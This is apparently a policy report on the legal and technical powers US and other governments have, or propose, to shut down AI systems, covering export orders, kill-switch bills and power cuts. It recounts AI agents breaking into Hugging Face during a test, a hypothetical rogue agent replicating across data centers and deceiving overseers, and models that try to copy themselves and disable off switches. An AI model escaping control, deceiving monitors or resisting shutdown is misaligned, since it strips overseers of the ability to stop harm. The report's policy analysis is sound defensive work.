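Anthropic took 279 minutes to turn off two models, longer than the 154 minutes it took to clear U.S. airspace after the order on September 11. Pilots had good reason to believe in the danger, whereas Amodei spent part of the day disputing it. The 279 minutes may therefore be a poor measure of how quickly engineers can disconnect a model when they agree that they should.

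The method would work much less well against a model outside the developer's control. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that it works only if developers are within US jurisdiction and have a good working relationship with the government. Chinese developers meet neither condition. A license requirement would also not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

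An export order could fail to stop a dangerous model even inside a cooperative American company. The June letter restricted only who could receive the models, so Anthropic could legally have kept running both for staff who were citizens or permanent residents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month, they were taking an internal test, and a ban on foreign users would probably not have prevented the break-in. The letter worked against Fable 5 because the feared danger came from the model's users.

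Bad relations between the administration and Anthropic make the timing harder to interpret. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a dispute over military uses of its models, so officials may have been quicker to punish it than a company they liked. A company on better terms with the government might also have agreed to a pause after the first call, without a letter. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before a release. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no order had required it to.

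## Existing US powers that could be used against an AI system

The June 2026 export order suited the danger officials feared, because the danger came from people using an American product. Officials would need a different power against an AI system acting on its own inside a data center. They have several, but Congress wrote most of them for other purposes, such as fighting wars, imposing sanctions or preventing blackouts.

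The table lists the main powers. The times are rough estimates of how long a first order would take to work once officials had chosen it, based on past uses of the same power or a similar one.

| Power | Trigger | Who must obey | What officials can order | Likely time | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department finds a security risk in an export | Anyone exporting US technology | Get a license before giving foreigners access | Hours | May not cover use of a hosted model |
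| IEEPA | President declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Freeze foreign property or stop dealing with named foreigners | Hours | Needs a foreign connection and exempts information |
| DPA | Officials find that national defense requires it | US companies | Fill government orders first, share out goods and services as directed, supply information | Days to weeks | Congress designed it to increase production |
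| Seizure warrant | Probable cause to suspect a crime | Whoever holds the property | Let agents take or copy computers and data | Hours to days | There may be no human suspect |
| Restraining order | Someone with a legal claim shows urgent, irreparable harm | The defendant and people acting with it | Stop a harmful activity | One to several days | Needs a claim and a defendant |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | President proclaims a national emergency or, for wired networks, war or the threat of it | Owners of communications equipment | Close it or hand over control | Unknown | May not cover data centers |
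| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary finds an electricity emergency | Power plants, utilities and grid operators | Generate, deliver or connect power | Hours | Congress designed it to keep power flowing |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | President declares a grid security emergency | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | Protect or restore the grid | Hours, but untested | The threat must be to the grid |
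| Federal cybersecurity directives | Known or suspected threat to government systems | Civilian federal agencies | Disconnect or repair systems | About a day | Do not bind companies |
| State emergency powers | Usually a governor's declaration | People and companies in the state | Varies, but can include taking over property | Hours to days | Stop at the state border |

### Export controls and sanctions

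Export controls are the only power in the table that the US government has used to take an AI model offline. It had already used them to restrict AI hardware. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes an "is informed" letter to the chipmaker Nvidia from August 26, 2022. The letter immediately required Nvidia to have a license to send certain chips to China and Russia.

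These export rules mostly don't cover published software, so they are weak against models whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department could try to stop a developer from posting the weights, but it might lose in court. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restricted speech before publication. According to the memo, the government might have a better case for restricting weights, because they only control what a computer does and people cannot read them.

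Sanctions under IEEPA would work best against a foreign company or criminal group that officials could name. The president could forbid American cloud companies to rent computers to it, possibly under the national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. According to the memo, it is unclear whether IEEPA's exemption for information would protect a transfer of model weights abroad. If a rogue agent belonged to nobody, officials might struggle to show that any foreigner had an interest in its property, the kind of problem that defeated part of the Tornado Cash sanctions.

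Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that export and investment controls depend on transactions. People can copy and use an open model without a transaction, so officials may have nothing to block.

### The Pentagon's threat to use the DPA

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get access to Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract ruled out using the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the company would not drop those limits. On Tuesday, February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday or face an order under the act.

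The day after that meeting, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the law's reach depended on which of two things the government wanted.

The government might want the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. It could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product and that it didn't offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. The act's regulations also let a company turn down a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favored the government.

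The government might instead want Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety limits, which would be harder to compel. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly require companies to supply things they do not already make. Some agencies have claimed that it does, but James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, replies that Congress should have said so plainly. Forced retraining might also violate free speech rights if a company's training choices count as expression, which courts have not settled.

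Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days. He also thought the government might not need to win a lawsuit if the threat alone made Anthropic give in.

When Anthropic did not give in, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead of using the DPA. The label restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Rozenshtein had already noted that such a label was badly inconsistent with a claim that the military could not do without the technology.

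The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California struck one down on August 27 (Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 votes to 1. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department's security concerns sufficiently grounded, and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The rulings came six and seven months after Hegseth's threat.

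### Why a production law is a poor way to stop something

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply something, which is what the Defense Production Act (DPA) is for. An order to stop would be a stranger use of it. The Act's priority power lets the government have its orders filled first, but it doesn't let officials shut a business down.

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips and a dangerous agent is running on 1,000 of them. The government places a priority order for 60,000. The company has to make room, but it can choose which customers to postpone, so it could leave the agent running. To be sure of displacing the agent this way, the government would have to rent all 100,000 chips, which would displace every other customer too.

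The allocation power looks more promising, since officials could try to direct chips away from a particular user. The Institute for Law & AI's memo suggests they could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, but considers this unlikely because it would be a far more aggressive use of the act than any before. The memo also states that the government has not used the allocation power since the Cold War, but FEMA used it in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks. The mask rule comes closest to a DPA stop order, but its purpose was to keep supplies available for American hospitals. A court might not accept it as a precedent for shutting down a product that the government did not want to redirect to other users.

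In an AI crisis, the act's power to demand information could be more useful. Section 705 lets the president get information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the act. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the DPA that made AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, though Trump later revoked it. Officials might use the same power to ask cloud companies which customers were running a suspicious system. Like most of the act, Section 705 will soon expire unless Congress extends it.

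### Warrants and court orders

Courts can act quickly when the government asks them to. A federal judge can approve a search warrant by telephone and issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the other side. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once.

The Justice Department has already used court orders to disable harmful programs on other people's computers. In April 2011 it got a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a criminal network of infected machines. The order let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent the infected machines a command to stop running the program. In April 2021 a Texas judge issued a warrant that let the FBI delete malicious programs from hundreds of American computers without telling the owners first. But preparing such an operation can take far longer than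 getting a judge's signature. The FBI got the 2021 warrant more than five weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the attack.

Investigators could find it harder to get a warrant when an AI system breaks into computers, because a warrant needs probable cause to suspect a crime, and most computer crimes require someone to act knowingly or intentionally. If no human meant the break-in to happen, it may not be a crime. This would probably matter less in the first hours, when investigators could seldom rule out a human attacker. A civil restraining order avoids the problem, but whoever seeks one needs a legal claim, which victims may have. Microsoft has used civil lawsuits since 2010 to take over internet addresses that criminals were using to control infected computers.

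Courts are less willing to make a company build something. In 2016 the government asked courts to force Apple to help unlock iPhones. Rozenshtein quotes one judge's objection that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". A developer ordered to write new shutdown software could make a similar argument, but its case would be weaker if it only had to use a switch it already had.

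### Networks and government computers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) allows the president, after proclaiming a national emergency, to close or take control of radio stations, as well as devices that emit radio waves and are suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI suggests in a memo that this definition of a device could arguably cover most of the computers used for AI, but doubts that courts would agree.

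A separate part of the section covers wired networks, which are more relevant to a data center, but it applies only if the president proclaims a war or the threat of one. That would be a drastic step against a danger with no enemy state behind it. Nobody has used the section this way, so there is little basis for estimating how long it would take. A president could sign the proclamation in minutes, but network companies might want a court's opinion before disconnecting anyone.

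Federal cybersecurity directives are much better tested. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to act against a threat. On the evening of December 13, 2020, it gave them until noon the next day to disconnect a SolarWinds network management product, because hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. CISA could probably make agencies stop using a dangerous AI product just as quickly, but the order would not bind companies, state governments or the military.

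### Electricity and the states

Emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act can also take effect within hours. The section lets the energy secretary require generation, delivery and connections, but it does not clearly let him order a utility to cut off a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing.

Recent orders affecting data centers were meant to keep the computers running. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their own generators during a heat wave, to leave more electricity for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). By then the department had issued six emergency authorizations since May for two large grid operators. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the operators had not yet needed to use them. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent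 blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that also allowed large customers to be moved to backup power.

Section 215A is closer to what officials would need. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order whatever measures are necessary to protect or restore the most important parts of the grid, for 15 days at a time. A cyberattack on the grid can count as such an emergency, so an AI system's attack on power stations might qualify, but an attack on hospitals or banks would not.

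States have a better claim to control the supply to an individual data center, because they regulate retail electricity. Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers* describes a Texas law that requires large power users to be disconnected in a grid emergency. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to cut a data center's power when residents need it, for instance in a heat wave. Both measures are meant for electricity shortages, but a utility that had installed the switches could also use them in an AI crisis if the law allowed it.

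Governors also have general emergency powers. California's emergency law covers cyberterrorism and lets the governor commandeer private property. In 2019 Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after cyberattacks on several school systems, but used the declaration to bring in technical help rather than to shut anything down. A governor might be able to act the same day against a data center in their own state, but not against one in another state.

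### Cutting the power to a rogue system

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by researchers at Brown University and elsewhere, is the most detailed study of whether officials could shut off power to an AI system. It concludes that if a system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

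They describe six responses, from the most precise to the bluntest.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has access that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
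| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data center companies | Too many companies must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad |

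Cutting the power is the last resort because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. Officials would consider it only if the developer would not or could not act, the system had compromised the people or tools meant to stop it, or nobody could agree quickly enough that it was out of control.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system could deliberately cause several of these failures at once, for example by deceiving the people in charge. They argue that it would therefore be misleading to calculate the risk as if the failures were independent. Under that assumption, four failures that each had a 10 percent chance would all happen in only 1 case in 10,000.

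The scenario is moderate. A mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting money from them. The company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

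Colgan and colleagues consider an AI agent that is causing serious harm from machines in an identifiable place. They chose this case over a threat to civilization because officials facing a threat that large might ignore the legal obstacles to a shutdown. They think the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts, with a power cut as a weak backup. Getting a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026).

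The legal finding may be a little too pessimistic, because companies may comply in practice even when an order's legality is in doubt. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours although it thought the order was wrong, and steel companies let the government take over their mills in 1952 before the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure. A utility might also obey a legally doubtful order or agree to a request. But it would have reason to hesitate, since an unlawful disconnection could expose it to large claims from every other customer in the building.

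Backup power is the stronger objection, because it would defeat even a legal order to cut power. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centers dropped 3 gigawatts of demand from the mid-Atlantic grid within seconds in 2026. In July 2024, a power line fault led data centers in Virginia to switch about 1.5 gigawatts of demand to their own supplies. Colgan and colleagues report that backup power kept data centers running in two recent events of this kind.

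Cutting grid power to a data center adds little unless the operator refuses to let anyone in. Many data centers store enough generator fuel to run for a day or more, and if harm doubles every 6 hours, one extra day multiplies it by 16. Officials would need to stop the generators as well, and anyone who could enter the building to do that could also turn off the machines.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and saying too little about how to stop it.

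### Matching the response to the incident

Officials can avoid many of these problems by choosing a narrower measure. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a shutdown can happen at several levels, including the chips, the building, the network and the software. Each level offers precise and blunt options. For example, a network company can block one address or thousands, and a data center can disconnect one chip or all of them.

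Each option also has what they call an "intervention owner", meaning whoever has the technical ability to carry it out. This may not be the company that made or owns the AI system. They suggest that officials answer four questions before giving an order:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive measure that would stop it?
- Who controls that measure, and how can officials reach them?
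- How will anyone check that it worked?

If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block the criminal's account without cutting off other users. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures from different companies.

A government's ability to use its powers against an AI system can depend on knowing who runs the system. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until four days after the attack became public. Before that, even a government with unlimited powers would not have known which company to contact.

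Officials can prepare some answers in advance, such as a list of emergency contacts at developers, cloud companies and data centers, but the answer to the first question depends on the incident. That question may also take the longest to answer, and the time they spend on it is part of the decision stage, before they use any legal power.

### A cooperative developer, an unwilling one and an unknown location

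**A cooperative developer.** A telephone call may be enough if the developer controls the system and is willing to stop it. The government would need legal powers mainly to reassure a company that fears breaking its contracts. The company would still need a way to stop everything at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set out to build shutdown procedures that could handle severe problems without waiting for a person. With such procedures, a shutdown could take minutes, and most of the reaction time would be spent noticing the problem and agreeing that it was real.

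If a developer were unwilling to cooperate, officials would have to choose a power that fits the danger. An export letter would help only if the danger came from foreign users. Otherwise a restraining order or a warrant would be the best choice.

Officials might also bypass the developer. Many AI companies rent at least some of their computers, and a cloud company or data center operator could disconnect those machines. That company would probably have less reason to resist than the developer, and a court order would give it a defense if the developer complained.

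Suppose government lawyers need 18 hours to collect evidence and write an application, a judge takes 4 hours to approve it, and the operator takes 2 hours to comply. The total is 24 hours, three-quarters of it preparation. If the lawyers had a draft ready and needed only 6 hours to fill in the facts, the total would fall to 12 hours. If harm doubled every 6 hours, it would grow 4-fold in that time instead of 16-fold. The lawyers would need to have practiced, but they could do this under existing law.

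**If nobody has located the system**, none of the powers in the table would be much use at first, because each requires officials to name a person, a company, a place or at least a piece of equipment. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, as Colgan and colleagues note, so the system could be in many more places than the few giant data centers that could have trained it, and some might be abroad.

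A court order can still help investigators find the AI system. Since 2016, federal rules have let judges approve remote searches of computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means. Investigators can also subpoena customer records from cloud companies. Meanwhile, the likely victims can repair their software, change passwords and disconnect important systems. Those steps do not stop the AI system, but they can reduce the harm it does even before anyone finds it.

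Officials might fall behind even after finding some of the machines. Suppose a system is running at 3 sites and sets up a new one every 8 hours, while officials can find and close one every 12 hours. After two days, it has added 6 sites and lost 4, so it is running at 5. Officials would have to work on at least two sites at once to reduce the total. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

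The options that do not depend on finding the system are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three: setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing a specialized AI to fight the rogue one. It considers them only for an imminent, catastrophic threat from a system spread around the world. The first two would disable many of the hospitals, banks and power grids that officials were trying to protect. Under the earlier decision rule, officials would therefore need to be almost certain of a catastrophe before using either.

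## Proposed AI shutdown powers and the dispute over them

Congress did not write any existing federal power with a runaway AI system in mind. In the second half of 2026, lawmakers in Washington and California proposed several powers that would let officials order a shutdown directly.

A shutdown law would mainly shorten authorization and implementation. Officials could sign an order without searching for a law that fits, and companies would already have a tested way to stop their models. In the earlier example of an escaped AI agent, authorization took 2 hours, implementation took 4, and harm doubled every 6. Removing both steps would cut the reaction time from 42 hours to 36 and halve the final harm. The remaining 36 hours go to detection and decision, which the law would do little to shorten.

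### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The table summarizes the bill.

| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices |
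| Which companies? | Those that run such a system, offer it to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the system's output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down |
| What must they report? | Any covered incident, within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Who can order a shutdown? | The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of CISA and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
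| How can a company object? | It can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The secretary can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
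- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

This trigger is very broad in some cases and narrow in others. Loss of control counts even without actual harm, so a coding agent that switched off a safety restriction to finish its work sooner might qualify. But if a criminal uses a model that follows instructions to attack a power company, officials would probably have to rely on the clause about deaths and damage, which means waiting for the harm to happen. Damage that starts at $1 million and doubles every 6 hours takes about 40 hours to reach $100 million.

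Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June export order and the Hugging Face intrusion (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)), but the government probably could not have used the emergency power in either case. Nobody had shown that the jailbreak behind the June order hurt anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion began during a company test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). Government lawyers could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's servers, but they would have to do so during an emergency.

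The revenue test could leave another gap. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in June would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so the bill would not cover it until later. Officials know least about newly released models. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, so the department might be able to close the gap.

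Naming one official should shorten the decision stage, since the secretary must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement. The 15-day reporting deadline, far longer than New York's 72 hours, would help much less because DHS cannot respond to an incident it does not know about.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable", with no limit in hours. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. To end one, a company would have to persuade the official who issued it or go to court. The D.C. Circuit took 476 days to reject the order that kept the Campbell coal plant open.

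The largest fine, $20 million a day, may not deter the largest companies. It adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The attorney general could also ask a court to force compliance, which would probably matter more than the fines.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

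### Other proposals in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That wording would let officials act before an incident occurs, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still collecting comments on the text.

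Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place a legal duty of care on AI companies. A power to block a release is useful before a model comes out, but less useful against a model that millions of people already use or one that escapes during training.

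Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers its own draft bill, which would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026)). Critics said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. After going through a disputed shutdown in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold for government action, but it also has a reason to want clear rules.

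These proposals differ on whether states could keep their own powers. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal government.

### California's plan

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, including a kill switch. He had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models costing over $100 million, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) explains the change partly by citing AI agents that had defeated companies'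 security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18, 120 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and would limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). A shutdown order would presumably take effect before any court reviewed it.

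Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). On December 7 a state senator introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving systems (KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Lawmakers could require shutdown plans without giving the state the power to order a shutdown, or do the reverse.

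| Proposal | When officials could act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Outline published, text to follow |
| Senate draft | When a model is unsafe | Reported in September |
| Anthropic's draft | When a catastrophe is imminent | Reportedly given to lawmakers |
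| California's recommendations | In an emergency | Legislation promised for January |

California could have more influence than most states because, by the governor's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. A state order to one of these companies could stop a model running on computers in Texas, if the company obeyed and federal law had not taken away the state's power to issue the order.

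### Europe, China and Britain

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. A developer that defies the Commission can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

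The European procedure suits a slow-moving danger better than a fast one. The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the developer, and it normally has to give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before acting, though it can skip that wait in urgent cases. Withdrawing a model from the European market would also not stop a copy running in another country, and it is unclear how far the power covers models that a developer uses only internally.

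China's government has fewer legal obstacles. Its national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, names AI safety as a risk, along with others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan covers disasters in general, so it is more useful for deciding who should respond than for working out how to stop a particular model. The country's Cybersecurity Law allows authorities, with the central government's approval, to temporarily limit network communications in an area during a serious public security incident. Chinese authorities showed they could do this when they cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009. But the early weeks of COVID-19 suggest that officials with broad powers can still be slow to recognize a crisis.

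On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but he indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until then, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act, but they did not use it even in the pandemic, so they might hesitate to first use it against a software company.

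### Whether to authorize shutdowns in advance

The American bills combine the idea that companies should be able to turn off their own models with the idea that the government should be able to make them do it. The two ideas have different critics.

The first idea is hard to argue against. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports Lieu's bill, points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers with good controls will be able to release products faster and sell them to more cautious customers. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build a switch even without a law, though they might test it less often than the public would want.

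The main argument for the second idea is that a legislature will probably be too late if it starts drafting only after an AI system has gained significant resources. RAND warns in its work on loss of control that containment may fail at that point. Supporters also point to June, when the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly", as Lieu's office put it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, says the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. He considers the bill only a first step, because it does little about the risk of human extinction.

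**Vague triggers.** Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill names the official, so the first part of that objection is weak against it. The objection is stronger against California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, notes that published summaries of both leave open what evidence would be enough to justify a shutdown.

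Supporters can reply that precise definitions fail too. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident fairly precisely, but its definition did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody can list every way a future AI system might cause harm, so any list short enough to apply quickly will leave something out.

**False alarms.** Most shutdowns ordered on weak evidence will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose officials pause a model whenever the chance of a real emergency reaches 5 percent, so that 19 of every 20 alarms are false. Suppose also that each day offline costs the company and its users $50 million, and that stopping the one real emergency saves $10 billion. Twenty pauses of one day each would cost $1 billion, far less than they save. If each lasted 18 days, about as long as the June shutdown, the pauses would cost $18 billion, which exceeds the savings.

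With these invented numbers, the length of the shutdown matters more than the standard of evidence for starting it. That makes the missing expiry date the most serious flaw in Lieu's bill. Congress could let the secretary order a pause of a day or two on fairly weak evidence, then require stronger evidence and someone else's approval to extend it. This would also make a vague trigger less dangerous, because a mistaken pause would be short.

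**Political misuse.** An administration could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes. This is a realistic worry, since a federal judge ruled in August that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation", although an appeals court later upheld a related action. Lieu's bill has some safeguards: the secretary would have to find that a specific kind of incident had occurred, respond proportionately and report to Congress. The June letter, by contrast, did not explain to Anthropic what the danger was. But officials who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still send another export letter, so the bill would protect companies only if Congress also limited the existing powers.

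**Harm to dependent services.** Businesses that build on a model could lose it without warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about Lieu's bill, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises companies to cover shutdowns in their contracts with AI suppliers. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. It also suggests milder steps, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. These options would help a hospital that relies on the model far more than the right to appeal would. They would help little if the earlier version had the same fault or if the hospital had never practiced switching.

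### Whether anyone could carry out the order

A legal order to stop a model has no effect if the model keeps running. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter of Lieu's bill, says that some of this behavior appeared in controlled tests. The evidence therefore shows that models may try to resist shutdown, but not how often they would succeed against a well-defended company.

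Lieu's bill also relies heavily on the company that receives the order. DHS could not use it to make a data center or network company disconnect a model unless that company itself met the bill's tests. If the developer's systems were compromised, officials would have to rely on the warrants, restraining orders and untested network powers they have now.

A developer that is willing and in control of its systems can stop a model very quickly. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It described this system after a research model gained limited access to the internet, which led OpenAI to pause its most advanced training and testing from September 20 to October 1. Anthropic took 279 minutes to comply with the June order, but that included reading a legal letter and deciding what it required. OpenAI's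 figure counts only the time after someone gives the instruction.

In the example of the escaped agent, cutting implementation time from 4 hours to 35 seconds would reduce the final harm from 128 to about 81. The faster halt would help only if the agent were still running on the developer's computers, because stopping a model's output does not remove programs it has already installed on other machines or stop a stolen copy of the model from running. Even 35 seconds would have been long enough for the Slammer worm to double four times.

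No federal law requires other developers to match OpenAI's system. The nearest thing to a national standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If those standards included timed shutdown drills observed by auditors, officials would learn in advance how long a halt takes.
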